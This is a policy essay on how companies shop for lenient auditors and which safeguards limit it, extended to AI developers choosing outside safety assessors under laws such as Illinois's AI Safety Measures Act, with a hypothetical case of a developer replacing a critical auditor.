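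An audit committee also learns much of what it knows about the auditor from the finance chief, who can complain of slow work and high fees without mentioning a disputed allowance. But committees probably still help. The better evidence comes from Carcello and Neal, who found that companies with more independent committees were less likely to dismiss their auditor after a going-concern opinion.

### Asking another accountant for a second opinion

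A finance chief who dislikes the auditor's answer can ask another accounting firm the same question. The PCAOB's *AS 6105* governs how that firm may respond. It derives from SAS 50, which the accounting profession issued in July 1986 while the SEC was considering what to do about opinion shopping.

The second accountant should consult the company's own auditor before giving a view on a specific transaction or on the type of opinion the company might get. The accountant has to explain this to managers, ask their permission, and ask them to let the auditor answer fully. Suppose the finance chief describes a December sale but leaves out that the customer may return the goods until March and that the auditor has already rejected the accounting treatment. The auditor can supply both facts.

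The consultation alerts the auditor that its client is seeking another opinion, which discourages companies that want to shop quietly. But it helps a company that wants to pressure its auditor, because it makes the auditor aware that it could lose the client.

A serious loophole in the original standard let accountants write reports on "hypothetical transactions" for an intermediary, such as a bank designing a deal to sell to many companies. There was no auditor to consult because no particular company was involved. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, wrote in a letter (SEC, 2002) that consultation had improved practice in ordinary cases, but that accountants writing these hypothetical reports knew only the description of the deal and, generally, the accounting result the intermediary wanted. He asked the profession to ban such reports, and the current standard does.

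Several gaps remain. The ban covers written reports, so it doesn't apply to a spoken answer about an unnamed company. Oral advice on a real transaction falls under the standard only if the accountant concludes that someone will rely on it as an important factor in a decision. Newsletters and speeches are generally exempt, so a company can often learn which firms accept a treatment by reading what they publish. A company can also pick a firm for its lenient reputation without asking it anything beforehand.

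Herdman gave no figures for the improvement, which would be hard to measure because there is no public record when an accountant declines to give a second opinion.

### Questioning the outgoing auditor

An incoming auditor must question the outgoing one before it finally accepts the client. The PCAOB's *AS 2610* lists the subjects:

- anything that bears on the managers' integrity
- disagreements over accounting or audit work
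- what the auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and weak controls
- why the outgoing auditor thinks the company is changing auditors
- dealings with related parties, and unusual transactions

The new auditor can ask the previous one, who probably knows, why the company changed auditors. This fills a gap in the disclosure rules, but investors don't benefit directly because both firms must keep the answers confidential.

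The company has to consent before its old auditor may talk to the new one. If the company refuses, the new auditor should ask why and consider what the refusal implies, but it may still take the job. The old auditor can also limit its answers, for example because it expects a lawsuit, as long as it says so.

The timing of a new auditor's inquiries to the outgoing one also helps a company shop for opinions. An auditor may bid for the work before making any inquiries, and when several firms are competing, the outgoing auditor need not talk to any of them until the company has chosen one. A company can therefore sound out four firms, and only the winner will hear from the outgoing auditor about their dispute, after it has been chosen.

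The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a set of staff reminders for auditors of smaller companies, suggests further questions for the outgoing auditor, such as whether managers were unwilling to make or extend their going-concern assessment when the auditor asked. It also warns that some outgoing auditors have closed or lost the right to practise, and may not answer.

This duty is most effective at preventing mistakes by honest auditors. A new partner who hears that two large customers have started paying late will do more than test the 3% allowance against past losses. But a partner who has already decided to go along with the client will accept the allowance even after hearing the same thing.

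### Banning late changes

Lennox suggests banning auditor changes late in the year. Managers would then have to decide whether to switch before they knew what their auditor was likely to conclude. They would also have less time to look for a compliant replacement, and the new auditor would have longer to find problems.

Half of the dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping came in the last 28 days before year-end or later, so a ban over that period would have blocked them. Starting the ban earlier would catch more, but it would also block more of the other dismissals, half of which came in the last 85 days before year-end or later. Many of those companies presumably had ordinary reasons to change auditors.

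A ban would also need an exception for resignations, since nobody can do a good audit under compulsion. Managers could then try to make the auditor resign.

### Compulsory rotation

A rotation rule forces a company to change audit firms after a set number of years. An auditor with a fixed end date has less to lose by displeasing its client. The auditor in the earlier example, with six years of profits ahead of it and certain to be dismissed if it refused, would give in if the client's chance of failing was below about 11%. With one year left, it would give in only if that chance was below about 2%. It would also know that a successor would soon read its files.

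But rotation also removes strict auditors, and it lets the company choose a lenient one without looking suspicious. When every company has to switch auditors, investors can learn little from a switch.

EU rules adopted in 2014 require listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms at least every ten years, although member states may allow a longer period if the company puts the audit out to tender or appoints two firms jointly. In 2011, the PCAOB asked for comments on a rotation rule for the United States. Companies and audit firms objected strongly, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB never adopted one.

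The evidence from other countries is discouraging. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025), a study of South Korea, reviews the research. In Italy, which required rotation long before the rest of the EU, one team found higher abnormal accruals under new auditors, while another found lower ones after adjusting for fees. A third found that changing firms brought no improvement beyond that from changing partners. Research in the Netherlands and India found poorer audits in an auditor's early years, while it was learning the client's business. In South Korea, audit fees rose and accruals didn't improve.

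Most of this research is about audit quality in general, which could stay the same if rotation prevented some opinion shopping but encouraged about as much. Rotation made Korean audit firms compete harder. In 2008 Samjung-KPMG built a showroom to demonstrate its audit methods to possible clients, and Anjin-Deloitte sent a proposal to every company that had to rotate. This is concerning because Newton and colleagues found more opinion shopping where local competition was stronger.

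### Compulsory retention

A retention rule instead forces a company to keep its auditor for a minimum period, so managers can't dismiss the auditor mid-term for issuing a warning. Korea fully enforced a three-year minimum for companies on its main exchange from 2000, and extended it to the smaller KOSDAQ exchange in 2002. From 2006 Korea also had a rotation rule, which limited an auditor to two terms in a row, but the legislature voted to repeal it in 2009.

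*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* uses this period to examine whether companies can opinion shop when the law decides whether they keep or replace their auditor. It adapts Lennox's method to predict which option would have given each company the lower chance of a modified opinion if it had been free to choose, and treats that option as the company's preference. The study calls a company a "disguised opinion shopper" if the law happened to require the option it preferred.

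| What the law required | Company-years | Matched the predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Change auditor | 494 | 180 (36.4%) |
| Keep auditor | 6,962 | 4,030 (57.9%) |

Among companies that had to keep their auditor, those that matched received fewer modified opinions, after adjusting for the previous year's opinion and the company's condition. This modest effect would lower a 50% chance of a modified opinion to about 45%. These companies also had higher discretionary accruals and more statistical irregularities in their accounts. Once free to choose again, they were more likely to keep the same auditor, which the study interprets as a reward for leniency. The study found no clear effect among companies that had to rotate.

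The word "shopper" is misleading here, because a company in the second year of a compulsory term did not choose its auditor that year. If it shopped at all, it did so when it first hired the auditor. The study includes the caveat that some companies may have matched by accident.

A more specific problem with the accruals result is that the model that sorts the companies uses profit and operating cash flow, whose difference is total accruals. Among companies that had to keep their auditor, the supposed shoppers had higher profits and lower operating cash flows than the others. Their accruals could therefore differ even if no auditor had been lenient.

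Keeping the same auditor is also weak evidence, since a company with clean opinions has little reason to leave. The study's "modified" category is very broad, covering about 55% of the audit reports, mostly because it includes explanatory paragraphs on matters such as dealings with related parties. Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers make up less than 2%.

The lack of an effect under rotation doesn't show that rotation prevents shopping either, because only 180 cases matched. The raw averages suggest that there was an effect. After a forced change, modified opinions fell sharply among the companies that the model predicted would gain from a change, and rose among the rest.

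Lee and colleagues (2024), whom the study cites, found less opinion shopping under Korea's retention rule than under free choice, and more under its rotation rule. The two papers can both be right, because retention may stop companies from leaving strict auditors while also protecting existing lenient relationships.

In Belgium, where auditors also serve three-year terms, Vanstraelen (2000) found that modified opinions became more common in the final year. This is puzzling because a fixed term protects auditors least in its final year. Auditors who expected to lose the client anyway may have felt freer to issue modified opinions, or auditors may have needed two years to learn where the problems were.

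### Letting a regulator appoint the auditor

If a regulator picks the auditor, the company can't shop for one and can't credibly threaten to replace it. Korea's regulator has done this since around 1990 for companies it considers likely to manipulate their accounts. A 2018 reform extended the practice to listed companies generally, which choose their own auditor for six years and then use one the regulator designates for three.

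Kim and Yi (2009) found that Korean companies with auditors designated by regulators had lower discretionary accruals than companies that chose their own. Stricter auditing could explain the difference, but regulators designated auditors mainly for companies already under suspicion, whose managers had reason to avoid inflating earnings while the regulator was watching. Troubled companies also write off more, which lowers accruals regardless of the auditor.

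When a regulator designates the auditor, the company can't turn to a rival firm, so it has little power to bargain over the fee. The new auditor also arrives without knowing the business. Designation works only if the regulator wants a strict audit. In China, local governments steered the companies they owned towards local auditors, who gave them cleaner opinions. A company can still pick a lenient auditor in the years when it is free to choose, and it may be able to press for a different partner within the designated firm.

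### Inspections and penalties

Regulators can also act against the lenient auditors that opinion-shopping companies look for. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. If inspections and penalties make lenient firms stricter, companies gain less by switching to them.

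Inspectors mainly judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, so an auditor that accepts an optimistic forecast and carefully documents its reasons may pass. Inspectors also review only a sample of audits, recently 64 at each Big Four firm, so they probably won't examine any given switch.

The PCAOB has changed a lot since the start of 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate took that provision out. In July 2025 its chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. According to *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, a note by the law firm Parker Poe, the SEC then removed four of the five board members, chose a retired EY partner as chair, and cut the budget by nearly 10%. Parker Poe expected milder inspection results and fewer enforcement actions.

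The results did become milder. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that chance would produce the Big Four's latest drop about 1 time in 14,000, and suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the staff had proposed. It notes that the board dated the four reports over nine weeks, whereas it had dated the previous year's reports all on the same day.

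The article presents this as speculation. The firms had already been improving for two years, and a calculation that rules out chance doesn't show whether audits got better, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors changed which audits they picked. A company's audit committee could find out more by asking its auditor which findings were in the draft report but not in the final one.

In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) also loosened its new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. A firm that finds a flaw in one audit would have to look for the same flaw in others only if the flaw could have left the firm with too little evidence or led it to a wrong conclusion. The changes take effect on 15 December 2026 if the SEC approves them.

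The board wants future inspections to concentrate on these quality-control systems, and that could be useful against opinion shopping. According to Chung and colleagues, the firms that took on more clients that shopped for opinions by switching auditors also did poorer audits for their other clients, so the problem may lie in how a firm accepts and handles clients. An inspector could list every client that joined a firm within a year of receiving a going-concern opinion elsewhere, and check how the firm decided to accept each one. Sampling individual audits would rarely reveal such a pattern. It is unclear whether a smaller PCAOB would do this.

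### Which routes each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | Route it blocks | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee control | Managers dismissing the auditor on their own authority | Influence over a friendly committee; unlisted companies; pressure on the partner |
| Consultation before a second opinion | Getting a favourable view by hiding facts from another firm | Informal questions; published views; choosing a firm by reputation |
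| Questioning the outgoing auditor | Moving to an honest auditor who doesn't know about the dispute | Moving to one who knows and accepts it; refusing consent |
| Ban on late changes | Switching once a bad opinion looks certain | Switching earlier; provoking a resignation |
| Compulsory rotation | Keeping a compliant auditor indefinitely | Choosing a lenient successor; pressure during the term |
| Compulsory retention | Dismissal in the middle of a term | Choosing a lenient auditor at the start; punishing a strict one at the end |
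| Appointment by a regulator | Choosing the audit firm, or threatening to replace it | Shopping in the years of free choice; pressing for another partner; political influence over the regulator |
| Inspections and penalties | Relying on a firm that does too little work | Lenient judgements with good paperwork; audits outside the sample; a weakened inspector |

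## AI developers who can replace a critical auditor

An AI developer that dislikes an outside assessor's findings can often hire someone else to examine its next model, much as a company can change auditors. The results of research on financial audits don't apply directly to AI audits, because AI audits are rare and have no standard form, but the same questions arise. Those questions will matter more from 2028, when Illinois will require the largest developers to have a yearly audit by an auditor they choose.

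### Who assesses AI systems, and on whose terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the field as it stood in December 2025. It covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Many of the outside assessors are small non-profits, such as METR, which tests for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which tests for deception. Some governments also have assessors, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff, while METR has between 21 and 50. In total, probably only a few hundred people do this work full-time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems.

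AI developers take part in outside assessments voluntarily and decide whom to invite. Philanthropists and the developers pay for most of these assessments. Most assessors get the same access as any customer, so they can question a model and read its answers but can't look inside it. A few have seen unreleased models, internal documents or a model's written reasoning.

The developer also has much control over when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public hears about it. The developer and assessor negotiate each contract separately and usually keep it confidential. Some developers don't name their assessors.

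Under these arrangements, a developer can drop a critical assessor without dismissing anyone, simply by not inviting them back for the next model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. The developer can change assessors at each release, and outsiders might never notice. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need a developer's goodwill to get access to later models, which may pressure them to avoid unwelcome findings. Access therefore works much like the future profits in DeAngelo's theory, and it could influence even a non-profit that takes no money from developers.

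Outside assessments of AI developers have become somewhat more open. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors, has a standard called AEF-1, which states that assessments should disclose who did them, what they covered, and any limits on access or publication. METR has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, which is closer to an audit than testing a model is. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks cover how a developer is run or whether it follows its own safety policies.

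### Proposals on choosing, paying and overseeing auditors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, favours leaving the choice with developers. Its report on third-party assessments describes members engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and giving them only the information they need. Outside assessments complement a developer's internal tests rather than replace them.

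The Forum's reasons are that assessors' methods vary in quality, few people combine technical skill with expertise in a field such as biological weapons, and some of the information would be dangerous if it leaked. These are also good reasons to let a developer drop an assessor that is incompetent or careless with secrets, though the Forum makes no recommendation about dismissal. They are much weaker reasons to let it drop one for being too critical, and outsiders can't easily tell why an assessor was dropped. Accreditation, which the Forum wants to develop, would address part of the concern about competence without leaving the judgement to the developer.

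*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It rates an auditor chosen by the company it audits as "lenient for re-selection", whereas one appointed by a public authority has to deliver quality to be reappointed. These ratings come from the auditing literature and describe ideal types. The nine cases don't measure how well each kind of auditor performs, and Stein and colleagues concede that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

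Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check a developer's management, security and scores on standard tests, under public oversight. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this.

Brundage and colleagues would also rely mostly on private auditors. They consider it essential that an auditor's payment doesn't depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work depends on it. Insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Insurers look promising because they would lose money if the auditor missed a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, since there is little evidence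 on how any of them works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

The proposals explicitly address opinion shopping. Standard contract terms would make it harder to find an auditor who accepts a narrower audit. An arbitrator would settle disputes that the developer and auditor can't resolve, and the developer's objections would go into the audit record. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. A body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials. The proposals also include a public tracker showing each developer's lead auditor and latest results, which would make a replacement visible the day it happened.

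Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or might sell audits, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But the Frontier Model Forum's account of current practice largely supports what they say about the conflict of interest.

### Laws that already let the audited company choose

Two laws outside frontier AI use this arrangement. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. It can't charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must publish the report, and if it removes confidential passages, it must send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals.

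New York City's rule on hiring tools, Local Law 144, is narrower. An employer can't use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can't shop for a clean opinion, but it might still prefer an auditor who makes choices about the data that favor it.

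The most important law for frontier AI is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring an independent audit of compliance. The Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from January 2028, hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's requirements on the framework and related disclosures.

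Section 10(d) of the Act contains the audit rules. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Its report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, list the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

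Section 10(d) has no rule about replacing the auditor. Unlike Item 304, which covers company accounts, it doesn't require a developer to announce the change, disclose disagreements or ask the outgoing auditor for a letter. Neither provision requires a reason for the change. Section 10(d) also doesn't specify who inside the company should choose the auditor. Readers could spot a change by comparing the signatures on two years' reports, unless the developer has redacted them.

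The duty to publish also begins only when the developer receives "the audit report". A developer that ends the contract after seeing a critical draft could argue that it never received the report. Even the state's copy of a finished report may have redactions, whereas EU regulators get the full text.

Unlike a company under accounting rules, a developer in Illinois also writes the framework that its auditor checks it against. If the auditor finds that the developer has broken a promise, the developer can weaken that promise for the future, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This may be easier than finding a friendlier auditor, though the public can see the change.

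Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the statute's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties give a company with revenue above $500 million a modest incentive to comply. Another problem, raised in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), is that the statute relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet.

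According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, two California laws passed in 2026 will set standards for AI auditors and bar anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A register could make opinion shopping harder if the state is willing to remove lenient auditors. Otherwise, it would mainly help developers find other auditors.

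The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get outside evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors. There are few such assessors, so a developer that had a dispute with one might plausibly say it couldn't find another.

In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a measure to make audits compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer can support compulsory audits and still want to choose its auditor.

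### How AI audits differ from audits of accounts

The last column of this table contains inferences from the accounting research. They are not findings about AI audits.

| Feature | Company accounts | Frontier AI | Likely effect on shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard opinions | A few recognised kinds | Mostly reports in the assessor's own words | Easier to conceal, but with less to gain |
| Comparable clients | Thousands | A handful of large developers | Easier, because statistics can't reveal it |
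| Number of auditors | Four large firms and many smaller ones | A few small organisations | Harder to find a replacement, easier to put pressure on the current auditor |
| Liability | Lawsuits and penalties after a failed audit | Unsettled | Easier if auditors have little to lose |
| Switching costs | The new firm has to learn the business | Low for tests from outside, high for audits with deep access | Easier for shallow tests, harder for deep audits |
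| Agreed standards | Detailed rules | No generally accepted criteria | Easier |

AI assessments have no standard opinions, so an assessor can soften a report in ways that outsiders won't detect. For example, the assessor can change "we found serious weaknesses" to "we identified areas for improvement." A developer gains less from softer wording than a company gains from avoiding a going-concern opinion, because no loan agreement depends on how an AI assessment is worded. That could change if insurers or government buyers begin to require a particular result.

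There are too few AI developers to study auditor changes with the methods that accounting researchers use. Lennox had 828 dismissals in the US data. If ten developers each have one audit a year, and 8% change auditors in a typical year, a decade will produce about eight changes, which is too few to estimate a predicted opinion difference. Journalists and regulators can examine eight cases individually, though, so each developer may attract more scrutiny than an ordinary company would.

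A shortage of qualified assessors can make a strict one harder to replace, but it can also make assessors more dependent on each client. Newton and colleagues found more shopping for internal-control opinions where audit firms had close local rivals, so a developer with only two or three assessors to choose from may be stuck with a strict one. Those assessors also have few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An assessor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers. If the Illinois law attracts new audit firms, developers will have more choice, and their threats to leave will become more credible.

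Liability matters more than it may seem. Suppose an assessor expects $3 million in future profit from a developer and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Giving way is then worth $1.5 million. If missing a serious danger would cost the assessor only $1 million, it gains by giving way even when it is certain that harm will follow. If the cost would be $10 million, it gains only when the chance of harm is below 15%. (This assumes that the developer, unlike a bankrupt company, survives and keeps paying.)

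Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that small auditors facing enormous lawsuits will refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices. Without that condition, the protection would remove much of an auditor's financial reason to resist a client.

The deeper an audit goes, the harder it should be to replace the auditor. A new auditor that tests a model through the same interface as a customer can start almost at once, while one that examines unreleased models and staff decisions may need security checks, secure rooms and months to learn how the developer works. But an auditor doing deeper work also has more to lose if it leaves.

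The lack of agreed standards is probably the most serious difference from financial auditing. Magee and Tseng showed that a client can pressure its auditor by threatening to leave only when competent auditors disagree, and AI assessors have many things to disagree about. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes reliable evaluations as notoriously hard to build and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that assessors' results are difficult to compare without technical standards. A developer could easily find an honest auditor with a more favourable view, and nobody could show that the choice was improper.

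### A hypothetical replacement

A hypothetical developer promises in its framework that outside testers will have 28 days with the final version of every model before release. It releases six models in 2029, and Auditor A finds that the testers had only 11 days with one and 9 with another. In October, A sends a draft report concluding that the developer has not substantially complied.

The developer replies that the testers had seen nearly finished versions of both models for several weeks. A rejects this argument because the last changes to a model can alter how it behaves. In November the developer ends the contract, citing cost, and hires auditor B. In January, B describes the two short tests as deviations in its report but concludes that the developer has substantially complied. The developer publishes B's report, while A's draft stays private.

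A and B could both be honest, because the Illinois Act doesn't define "substantially complied." Keeping a promise for four models out of six might or might not qualify.

The timing is suspicious and may point to opinion shopping, since the developer left after seeing the draft and before A could finish. If B charges more than A did, the stated reason is probably false. The best evidence would be a conversation with B before the hiring. If the developer asked B whether access to a nearly finished model would count, and B said yes, then the developer hired B knowing it would accept that access. But A might also have missed deadlines or mishandled confidential files, which would have given the developer a good reason to leave.

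Researchers can judge whether the switch worked more easily here than in most accounting cases, where they have to estimate what the outgoing auditor would have concluded, because A wrote its conclusion in a draft. The draft isn't perfect evidence, since A might have changed its mind after further argument. An oversight body could check A's conclusion by giving a third auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for inspections. If several auditors repeated the work and most agreed with B, A was probably too strict. The developer might still have been opinion shopping, but it would have avoided a finding that most auditors wouldn't have made.

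The question of harm is the hardest of the three because serious AI incidents are much rarer than the bankruptcies and restatements that accounting researchers can count. Suppose the short tests raised the yearly chance of a serious incident from 1% to 2%. The chance of five years without an incident would fall only from 95% to 90%, so five years without one would be almost no evidence about whether B was right.

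A more direct check would be for testers to complete the missing work, spending the remaining 17 days on the first model and 19 on the second. If they found a dangerous fault that they could have reported before release, the public lost a warning it needed. If they found nothing, the missed days probably did little harm this time, although the developer still broke its promise. The nearest equivalent of a restatement would be the developer withdrawing an earlier safety claim. As with restated accounts, one would have to check which auditor had approved it.

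The developer could have got the same result without hiring B. If it had told A in October that it was "reviewing its options", A might have rewritten its conclusion. The published report would then carry A's signature, and there would be no change of auditor to investigate.

### The records needed to judge it

| Record | What it would help to establish | What section 10(d) of the Illinois Act requires |
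|---|---|---|
| Engagement terms for both auditors, including scope, access, fees and grounds for ending the contract | Whether B had an easier job than A, and whether the change saved money | A description of the methods and the information reviewed, but not the contract |
| Dated draft findings | What A was going to conclude, and when the developer knew | Nothing |
| A log of disagreements and how the two sides settled them | Whether an auditor who changed its mind had new evidence | An explanation of material deviations, but not of disputes about them |
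| The reasons for the change, and who made the decision | Whether the stated reason fits the fees and dates | Nothing |
| A statement by the outgoing auditor | Whether A accepts the developer's account | Nothing |
| Earlier contacts with B and with any other candidates | Whether the developer knew B's view before hiring it, and who had turned the job down | B's conflicts of interest, but not its earlier advice |

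The outgoing auditor's statement would need special protection. A developer in Illinois may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises, restricting note-taking, forbidding the auditor to keep copies and imposing confidentiality. These precautions can be reasonable when the files describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. But they might leave the outgoing auditor with no evidence of what it found and no right to talk about it, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client keeps its own working papers.

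A contract signed before any dispute arises could require the developer to store the outgoing auditor's drafts and notes securely, and allow the auditor to discuss them with its successor and the regulator. The public would need only the date of the change, the stated reason, whether there was an unresolved disagreement, and whether the outgoing auditor agrees with the developer's description of it. The developer could disclose all of this without publishing anything about how the model works.
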